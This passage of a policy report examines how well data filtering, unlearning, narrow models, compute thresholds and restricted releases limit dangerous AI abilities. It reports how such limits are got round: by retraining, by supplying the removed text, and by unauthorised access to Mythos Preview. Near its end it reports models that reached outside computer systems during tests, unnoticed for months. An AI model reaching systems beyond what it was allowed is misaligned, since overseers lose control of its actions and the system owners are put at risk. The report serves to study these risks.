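| Retraining on harmless text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Long retraining on hazardous text | Substantial resistance | Failed much earlier |
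| Passage containing the answer | Failed | Held |
| Retraining and passage together | Failed | Failed |

Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one, but none withstood retraining combined with supplied text. The two protections together therefore do not guarantee safety against someone who has the model's parameters and the relevant papers.

A filtered model can still use the missing material if someone supplies it, but this weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could filter the model for everyone and connect it to a database of the missing material only for users it has vetted, such as vaccine researchers. The restriction would then depend on access to the database, which the company can log and revoke.

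### Filtering word by word

Filtering whole documents is crude. If a newspaper article about a hospital's finances contains two sentences on treating an infection, the filter must either discard the article or let those sentences through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

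The researchers first trained a classifier to label each token from its context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. They then tried two ways to filter the medical tokens. One lets the model read them as context but doesn't train it to predict them, and the other replaces them with a blank marker.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. After token removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on questions from two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had more effect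 on larger models.

Rathi and Radford also tested how hard it is to put the knowledge back, which the figure of 7,000 does not measure. They retrained the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered one. The largest model needed 13 times as much text after token removal as a model treated with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, tenfold or more. The two experiments differed in subject, model size and unlearning method, so it isn't clear which result would hold for the next filtered model.

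Token filtering also made it easier to train a model to decline questions about the removed subject, which a developer may prefer to having it make up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

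Filtering the training data of a commercial product may achieve less than these experiments suggest. OpenAI reduced the biology-related data used to train gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The company expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but the model's results were in line with the trend. Reducing the data is a milder step than removing it, and the two models may have differed in other ways. Still, until someone tests a model, little can be inferred about what it can do from a developer's statement that it "filtered" the training data.

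### A genome model trained without certain viruses

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA instead of text. It predicts the next letter of a genome from the letters before it, and biologists can use it to design new sequences or to judge whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two main versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They published the parameters, the code and the training data.

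Because anyone can download the model, its developers left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants) out of the training data. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses dangerous to people. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria.

Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. Its estimates of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. These checks are better than most developers offer because they cover both prediction and design. Brixi and colleagues also warned that further training for a particular task might get around the exclusion.

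In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), outside researchers Black, Hanke and colleagues tested that warning and concluded that retraining can partly restore the missing abilities. The effect was modest, and on one prediction task the retrained model did slightly better than chance and much worse than an existing specialised tool. The researchers did not test whether the model could design viruses, which is the greater worry, and they noted that limited computing power may have limited the model's performance. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also examined Evo 2 and concluded that retraining can overcome the exclusion in some circumstances and that the exclusion should not be the only defence.

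Neither study could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on the excluded viruses, because no such model exists. This makes it hard to tell how much ability the exclusion removed, and therefore how much of that loss retraining reversed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, avoided this problem by training matched models, with and without viral data, at five sizes up to 3 billion parameters. These models work with proteins instead of DNA.

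As intended, the filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect grew with model size. But retraining on the withheld data restored almost all of the lost performance, and for the largest model the computing cost less than $80. Excluding the data would therefore not be enough to stop a competent person who has it from restoring these abilities, and most of the relevant data is public. The result does not show that someone could make a weapon for $80, because Maiwald and colleagues measured general abilities and not the capacity to cause harm.

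Larger models need more training to recover the removed knowledge, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. The evidence conflicts on whether recovery also takes a larger share of the original training effort as models grow. Maiwald's team found that the share rose when they measured how well models predicted protein sequences, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it fell for language models.

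### The price of getting the knowledge back

Filtering and unlearning make hazardous knowledge more expensive to obtain from a model. The guarantee they can support is therefore about cost: an attacker with less than a certain budget, and only certain tools, will not get the knowledge from this model. The budget has to cover every route open to the attacker, and he will take the cheapest:

attacker's cost = the lowest of (cost of retraining, cost of supplying the information as text, cost of using another model)

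Retraining requires computing, suitable text and some skill. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of Deep Ignorance's 10,000-step test would cost about $50 in computing. They treat this as enough to reverse the safeguard, but O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models resisted up to that point, so full recovery might cost more. The test's 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the text on which the models first trained, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't a very large amount.

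The researchers expect finding suitable text to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble something comparable. If they are right, filtering is much more effective for knowledge that is scattered and hard to judge than for virus sequences that are available in public databases. It is unknown whether a smaller or less carefully made collection would also be enough for an attacker.

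Tests can only put an upper limit on the cost of restoring a removed ability. If researchers restore one for $80, the cost is at most $80. Failing after 10,000 steps shows only that the attacks they tried didn't work, and someone with a better method may succeed for less. A developer who states a minimum cost therefore has to list the attacks that testers tried and how much they spent on each.

The need to retrain an open-weight model may also hinder only the first attacker, who can publish the result for others to download. If another developer has already released an equally capable model without any filtering, attackers can download that one and skip the retraining. Filtering by one company therefore achieves much more when its competitors do the same.

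Finally, the guarantee needs a date, because computing gets cheaper and methods of attack improve while a published model stays the same. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can withdraw the model when somebody finds a cheaper way around the safeguard. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot, so it has to choose an attack budget high enough to deter attackers years later.

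## A specialised model for drug discovery

Filtering a language model's training text leaves a general model with a gap in its knowledge. A developer can also build a narrow model that does only one job. Unlike a general model given a narrow job, it needs no instruction to stay on topic, because it has no other abilities. For example, a program that only designs molecules cannot write a phishing email. Several researchers argue that narrow AI is safer for this reason. MegaSyn, a commercial drug discovery program, is a good test of this argument.

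### A thought experiment with MegaSyn

MegaSyn proposes new molecules that might work as medicines. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the small American company that owns it, normally set it to favour molecules likely to act on a disease and avoid those likely to be toxic. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about the possible misuse of AI in drug discovery. The company's scientists had used computers in drug research for decades but had never considered such misuse.

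For the talk, they changed the model's objective so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for predicted toxicity. Some were known chemical weapons, although none of these were in the training data. Many others were new, and the model predicted that they would be more toxic than the known weapons. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the result in 2022. Ekins, the company's chief executive, says in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that they had left out some details and that the editor and reviewers cut more.

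A model can avoid toxic molecules only if it can predict which molecules are toxic, and the same predictions can be used to search for toxic ones. Better predictions therefore make the medicines safer but also make misuse easier. The developer of a language model can remove text about pathogens from the training data with little effect on the model's other abilities, but removing what MegaSyn has learned about toxicity would make it worse at finding safe medicines.

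Leaving the known weapons out of the training data didn't prevent the model from generating them, because it had learned general relationships between a molecule's structure and its effects. The genome model Evo 2, by contrast, did badly on the viruses its developers excluded. How well excluding data works probably depends on how much can be inferred about it from the data that remains.

Two limits applied to MegaSyn, and only one held during the experiment. The model stayed within its capability restriction, since it only proposed molecules. It avoided toxicity only because of a chosen objective, which the company's own staff could reverse at any time.

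### From a prediction to a weapon

The scientists did not make or test any of the molecules. Ekins, in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, calls the work "incredibly preliminary" and says the team stopped once the model had generated known weapons, which they took as validation. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules are toxic.

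The known weapons on the list are evidence that the model's scores have some predictive value, but they are little guide to how often it was wrong about the other molecules. Many of the new molecules were unlike those used to train the toxicity model, which makes its predictions about them less reliable. Searching for the highest scores also tends to pick out molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates. If only one molecule in 1,000 were as toxic as predicted, the list would still contain 40 of them, but a person would have to make and test about 1,000 molecules to find each one. The lack of testing therefore makes the list much less useful to a would-be attacker, but it does not show that the list is harmless.

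Making a molecule is also much harder than proposing one. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply to the paper, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that such models are easy to repurpose for harm but thought a real threat very unlikely. He argued that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule can be made at a reasonable cost, that a usable weapon needs other properties besides toxicity, and that an attacker has little reason to look for new weapons when existing ones are lethal enough. The first point may weaken as chemistry software improves, but the other two don't depend on software.

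The difficulty of synthesis protects against some attackers more than others. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes laypeople, committed small groups with some equipment, and states. Laypeople are very unlikely to get from a list of molecules to a weapon. States have the chemists and can also build their own models, so restricting MegaSyn would hardly slow them down. Small groups are the hardest to judge. The paper's example is the cult that made a chemical weapon and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, which shows that the difficulty of synthesis doesn't stop every private group. The cult also used a known weapon, which supports von Csefalvay's view that designing a new molecule is not the main obstacle.

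An attacker without a laboratory may need a supplier, who can refuse the order. This check is useful where suppliers apply it, but Urbina and colleagues considered commercial synthesis poorly regulated. Companies that make DNA to order pose a similar problem in biology. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes work on screening orders by what the DNA does, which it predicts will need carefully chosen data and probably several rounds of development.

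These replies suggest that MegaSyn would be unlikely to lead to an attack. But the protection they describe comes from laboratories and suppliers, not from the model being narrow. Someone trying to make the same molecules would face the same obstacles if a general model had proposed them.

Ekins recommends training scientists to recognise misuse, keeping a human involved, and letting users reach a model only through an interface its owner controls. The company planned such restrictions for its own models. Von Csefalvay objects that regulation would hinder the overwhelming majority of users, who have benign aims, without stopping a determined adversary. This is a strong objection to broad controls on research software, and Ekins also worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a wider attack on science. The objection is weaker when a company checks who uses its own commercial product,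 since the checks are a small inconvenience to honest customers and could stop a less determined person.

### The case for narrow systems

The main argument for narrowness is that narrow systems are more predictable. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes a system's scope (the fields in which it works), its behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and its results. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess, so only its results are unpredictable. With a general model, all three can be unpredictable. GPT-4's developers trained it to produce text, and it acquired abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. MegaSyn fits this account well, because its results surprised the company but it did nothing outside chemistry.

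Aguirre also describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (the breadth of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks systems with a high degree of all three are the most powerful and carry the most risk. Researchers, developers and officials used the same scheme when they set priorities for safety research at an international meeting in Singapore in 2026.

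AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly competent but has little autonomy or generality, and people can control it easily. A self-driving car that drove better than any human would be autonomous as well as competent, but it would still pose little risk of escaping human control because it could only drive.

Aguirre favours what he calls tool AI, which supports human decisions and stays under control. This category is broader than narrow AI because it can include a general model as capable as an average person, if its developers can guarantee control over it. He thinks such guarantees are possible in principle but that today's general systems lack them.

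In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler had already proposed building many separate AI services instead of a single system that can do everything. Each service would perform a task for somebody "in bounded time with bounded resources", as he put it in a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name. Together the services could eventually cover almost every task, including the development of new services. One advantage is that engineers can train and test each component intensively, which is hard when a single network has learned everything at once.

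Drexler limits each service's task, but not necessarily its knowledge. His example of a safe service is translation, which may require broad knowledge of the world. A translation system that understands medicine will handle a patient's records better, but it will still only translate them. This limit holds if the system can do nothing except translate, which is not true of a general chatbot instructed to translate.

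Developers have not followed Drexler's plan closely. He doubted that training one system for tasks as different as conversation and AI research would have a compelling advantage, but a single language model now does both. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he acknowledges that language models turned out very different from anything he had anticipated, but maintains that his general model fits the present quite well. He is partly right, since many products combine a language model with separate tools such as search engines and calculators. But the language model at the centre of such a product is much more general than the components he had in mind.

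### Which risks narrowness reduces

A system that lacks autonomy and generality is unlikely to pursue goals of its own. MegaSyn could not attack other computers, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation, because it can neither plan an attack nor act on them. It also will not be used in a field its developers never considered, such as banking or nursing.

It is also easier to list what might go wrong with a narrow system, as Khlaaf argued about systems with a defined operating envelope, but someone still has to make the list. The scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a narrow model and decades of experience, yet they thought of misuse only after an outsider asked them to speak about it.

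Being easy to control does not protect a tool against misuse, because it will also do what a malicious user wants. When the scientists reversed MegaSyn's objective, the model carried out the new one. Drexler listed the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of his own proposal. A general chatbot may refuse a request for a poison, but MegaSyn had no comparable safeguard.

A narrow system can also fail at the task it was built for, as Epic's sepsis model did in hospitals. A drug-discovery model might rate an unsafe molecule as safe. Laboratory and clinical tests exist partly to catch such mistakes, so here too the protection comes from outside the model.

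Finally, a narrow system can become part of a larger one. Drexler expected developers to build broad abilities by combining narrow components, such as vision, planning and speech in a self-driving car that talks to its passengers. Similarly, if a general AI agent can operate a program that designs molecules, the agent supplies the autonomy and generality while the program supplies the expertise in chemistry. The combined system has all three of Aguirre's properties, so a safety argument based on the program's narrowness would no longer apply, even though nobody has changed the program.

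### Tools for biological design

Biologists use many specialised AI models, for example to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. The tools are therefore a wider test of whether narrow AI is safe, and researchers have begun to rate their potential for misuse.

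The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 (23 per cent) red, indicating high concern, and 15 (26 per cent) amber, meaning that each needs a follow-up assessment. Nearly half of the tools therefore raised enough concern to call for some further step, even though all of them are narrow.

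These shares describe leading tools, and the figure for all biological tools may well be lower. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index considers a tool's maturity and availability as well as whether its capabilities would be useful for misuse. They also point out that it does not name the tools, which limits what outsiders can check. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would also help people who want to misuse them.

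A red rating means that a tool has potential for misuse, not that someone could carry out an attack with the tool alone. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, found that current models have limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes progress in early 2026 as steady and incremental. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of countermeasures, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

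Few of the tools have safeguards that would matter if those thresholds were crossed. Of 375 biological AI tools in one survey, only 3 per cent had any. Eight of the 13 red tools are fully open source, so their developers cannot control access through an interface, which is what Ekins recommends. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that the tools have many developers in many countries, so self-regulation is less likely to succeed than among the few companies that build the largest language models.

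Recent assessments pay more attention to how people combine these tools with other technology. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to combining general AI models, biological data and manufacturing, each useful on its own. It considers the most immediate danger to be that AI lowers the barriers for people with less expertise. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concentrates on tools that help with design and experimental planning, especially when AI agents use them. It treats many tools for classification and quality control as a lesser concern. Sorting narrow models this way is better than sorting them by narrowness alone, because it considers what a tool contributes to a larger system.

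RAND plans to replace its one-off ratings with a continuously updated observatory, because new tools appear often and existing ones become easier to obtain. The observatory will include a calculator that helps developers estimate the risk of their own tools and find suitable safeguards. RAND states that the result will not serve as a safety certificate. A developer's estimate could also become outdated even if the tool doesn't change, for instance when a new AI agent enables people to use the tool who couldn't before.

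## Small models and restricted releases

A limit on an AI system's size can refer to the computing power used to train the model or to the number of people allowed to use it. A model trained with little computing power may lack a dangerous ability altogether, but a powerful model with fifty customers has the ability, so its safety depends on what those customers do with it and on whether the developer can keep everyone else out.

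### What a compute threshold is for

Regulators usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rough rule is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology had 6.9 billion parameters and read 550 billion tokens, so each took about

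6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to society, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the cost of computing at the time at about $7 million for a model at the European threshold and about $70 million for one at California's.

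A developer whose model crosses the European threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on criteria such as its number of users. The threshold therefore determines which models regulators examine first. A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP avoids the automatic duties, but staying below the threshold does not show that its model is safe.

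Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an initial filter of this kind. They compare thresholds to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full risk assessment. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model or its data. The measure is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

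They also accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, but none of these links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then explain about a quarter of the variation in risk between models.

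Training compute is the weakest proxy for risk when models are specialised. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology generally need about one-hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European threshold would miss most biology tools, including many that could help someone misuse biology.

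### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that thresholds "are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. When she wrote, no model in use met the American threshold, so that rule rested on a prediction that larger models would be dangerous. She thought researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

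She also pointed out that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This example is weaker than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. Her broader point still holds, since better data and training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

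Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures to address the weakness of relying on compute alone. But if the threshold covered the top 5 per cent of models and a dangerous ability spread to the rest, regulators would still examine only the top 5 per cent.

Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker less than the titles suggest. They do not think compute should settle which safeguards a model needs, and they want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. The main disagreement is over how quickly the link between compute and ability weakens. Heim and Koessler expected it to weaken gradually, and thought improvements after the main training run were unlikely to let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

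### How much ability fits below the threshold

Suppose that better methods make training three times as efficient every year. An ability that first took 10^25 FLOP takes a third of that after one year and a ninth after two:

10^25 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of that ability from $7 million to about $400,000 in two years.

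Published estimates of the efficiency trend vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Some estimates of how fast developers reproduce an ability that already exists run as high as 60-fold. The disagreement is partly about what to count, because some newer models need less training for a given ability but more computation for each answer.

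| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years for an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP | Time until an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. This is the price of running a model, and its fall partly reflects cheaper hardware and competition between companies, so it isn't another estimate of training efficiency. It matters for misuse because an attacker usually runs a model that someone else trained.

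Models released since 2023 show the effect on the thresholds. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index, and estimates training compute where it can.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
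| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is below the European threshold but scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, which is above it. It scores about the same as Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 86 times as much compute. Epoch AI marks the Grok estimate as speculative, and the comparison doesn't separate better training from improvements made afterwards. But even if the estimate is several times too high, Heim and Koessler seem to have underestimated how much ability developers would soon fit into a model of a given size.

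A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models because the largest training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators could therefore spend much of their time on large models that turn out to be harmless while missing more capable ones below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce their workload but leave more models uncovered.

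### Distillation and computation at run time

A developer can also make a capable small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers. In May 2025 DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning written by its much larger R1. Epoch AI lists the small model at 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. GPT-4 scored 31 per cent in 2023, little better than guessing. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real gap between the two models is probably smaller.

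Most of the computing behind a distilled model went into training its teacher. The AI Act's introductory text counts the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's total, but doesn't mention the computing used to train the teacher that generated the data. If regulators leave that out, a distilled model can stay far below the threshold while having much of its teacher's ability.

Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the original training compute. Heim and Koessler cite research which found that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would leave these improvements out of the measurement, because developers modify a model repeatedly, and would set a lower threshold to allow for them.

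Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers. If a small model writes working attack code in only 5 per cent of attempts, someone who runs it 50 times has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of getting at least one working program, assuming the attempts are independent. They can find it by testing each program on a copy of the target. Repeated attempts are less useful for tasks where success is hard to recognise, such as designing a new molecule.

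*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes rising efficiency as the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation based on compute, and lists distillation, fine-tuning and run-time computation as further problems. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms of thresholds but argues that compute remains an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance, and recommends closing the loopholes. This is a good defence of using a threshold to find models that need testing, but it doesn't justify a developer treating a model below the threshold as safe without testing it. Small models can also misbehave in unexpected ways, since researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters.

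### How soon anyone can run a frontier model

A company that keeps a powerful model on its own servers controls who has access to its capabilities until someone publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its index. The real lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

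Estimates for hacking ability are similar. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in October. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, stressed that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These findings are compatible because closed models improved so quickly in 2026 that a half-year lag was a considerable disadvantage.

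Some of these models also run on home computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. A person who runs a model this way doesn't need an account with an AI company, and no company can see what they ask.

Open-weight models can already do some dangerous work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

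### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, an ability that helps attackers as well as defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to a group of named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start.

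The access controls are a capability restriction for outsiders, who cannot use the model without access. The requirement that partners use the model defensively is a scope limit, since the model could also help them attack other people's software.

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced, despite the restriction on access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group combined this person's access with information from an earlier data breach at another company to guess where the model was. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they guessed its web address.

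Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The evidence of access is fairly strong, because screenshots and a live demonstration supported Bloomberg's account (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim that the group did not use the model for hacking comes from a single unnamed person. As far as the reports show, the group had access to the model but not to its parameters, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. But according to Bloomberg, the group was still using the model two weeks after the announcement.

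David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". A small risk per person can make a leak likely when that many people have access. If 4,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is 98 per cent (1 − 0.999^4000), compared with about 10 per cent for 100 people. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but one leak to a group of enthusiasts is weak evidence for that.

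In June, Anthropic extended the project from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 and required each new one to meet security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The requirements made sense after a leak through a contractor, but the expansion increased the number of people who could cause another leak.

### One model, two versions

Restricted releases have since changed form. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted for work in security or the life sciences. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' Mythos usage records for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

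OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers.

This arrangement lets the public use a model's other abilities with little loss of performance. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. But the public is now using a model that has the dangerous abilities, and only the safeguards block access to them. An outsider had to find a way to reach Mythos Preview, whereas he can open an account for Fable 5.2 and try one wording after another to get past the safeguards. The small deployment of Mythos is therefore weak evidence about the risk from the model as a whole, which depends largely on how well Fable's safeguards withstand determined users.

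### What a small release changes

Expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate and the average severity. Suppose people make 100 million requests a month to a generally available model, and one in 10 million leads to a cyberattack costing $5 million. The model would contribute to ten attacks a month, costing $50 million in total.

Limiting the release to partners who make a million requests a month would cut the expected cost to $500,000 a month, or one attack every ten months. If vetting also made malicious requests ten times rarer, there would be one attack about every eight years, though each would still cost $5 million. For a harm that society could not recover from, having few users does not by itself show that the remaining probability is acceptable.

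A restricted release can reduce severity indirectly if the partners use the time to prepare. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Later attackers can't exploit the flaws that partners fix, but repairing a flaw and getting users to install the repair takes longer than finding it. If the lag that AISI measured in July held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. They might take longer, because AISI considered Mythos Preview's hacking ability one of the largest jumps it had seen, but the restriction still gave defenders months rather than years.

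The price of a small release is weaker evidence. By the rule of three, n uses without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/n. If the developer then expands to k times as many uses, the number of failures that would still be consistent with the clean record is

(3/n) × (k × n) = 3k

After a trial with no failures, the number of failures that could plausibly follow depends only on how many times larger the next stage is, whatever the size of the trial. If Anthropic's fourfold expansion in June quadrupled the number of uses, having no failures until then would have been compatible with up to about 12 over the next equally long period. If Anthropic had instead gone straight to a public release with 1,000 times as many uses, the figure would have been about 3,000. This is a good reason to expand in stages and pause between them to look for failures, as long as the developer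 has not published the model's parameters and can still withdraw it.

The rule of three holds only while the users stay the same, and engineers looking for flaws in their own company's software make different requests from a criminal trying to break into a hospital's network. Vetted partners are, however, more likely to notice a failure and report it.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer with doubts about a model is usually right to keep it internal, which excludes most people who would misuse it. But employees still use the model, often to write software and run experiments, and they may give it access to valuable code and computing power. A spy or a dishonest employee could also steal its parameters.

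A model can also cause harm outside the company before its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that several of Anthropic's models, including an internal research model, gained access to outside computer systems during security tests. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

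A system with few users can still be used many times, as the number of records Anthropic had to search shows. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent day and night for a handful of staff. At a failure rate of one in a million, 481 million runs would contain about 480 failures, and the staff could easily miss them.

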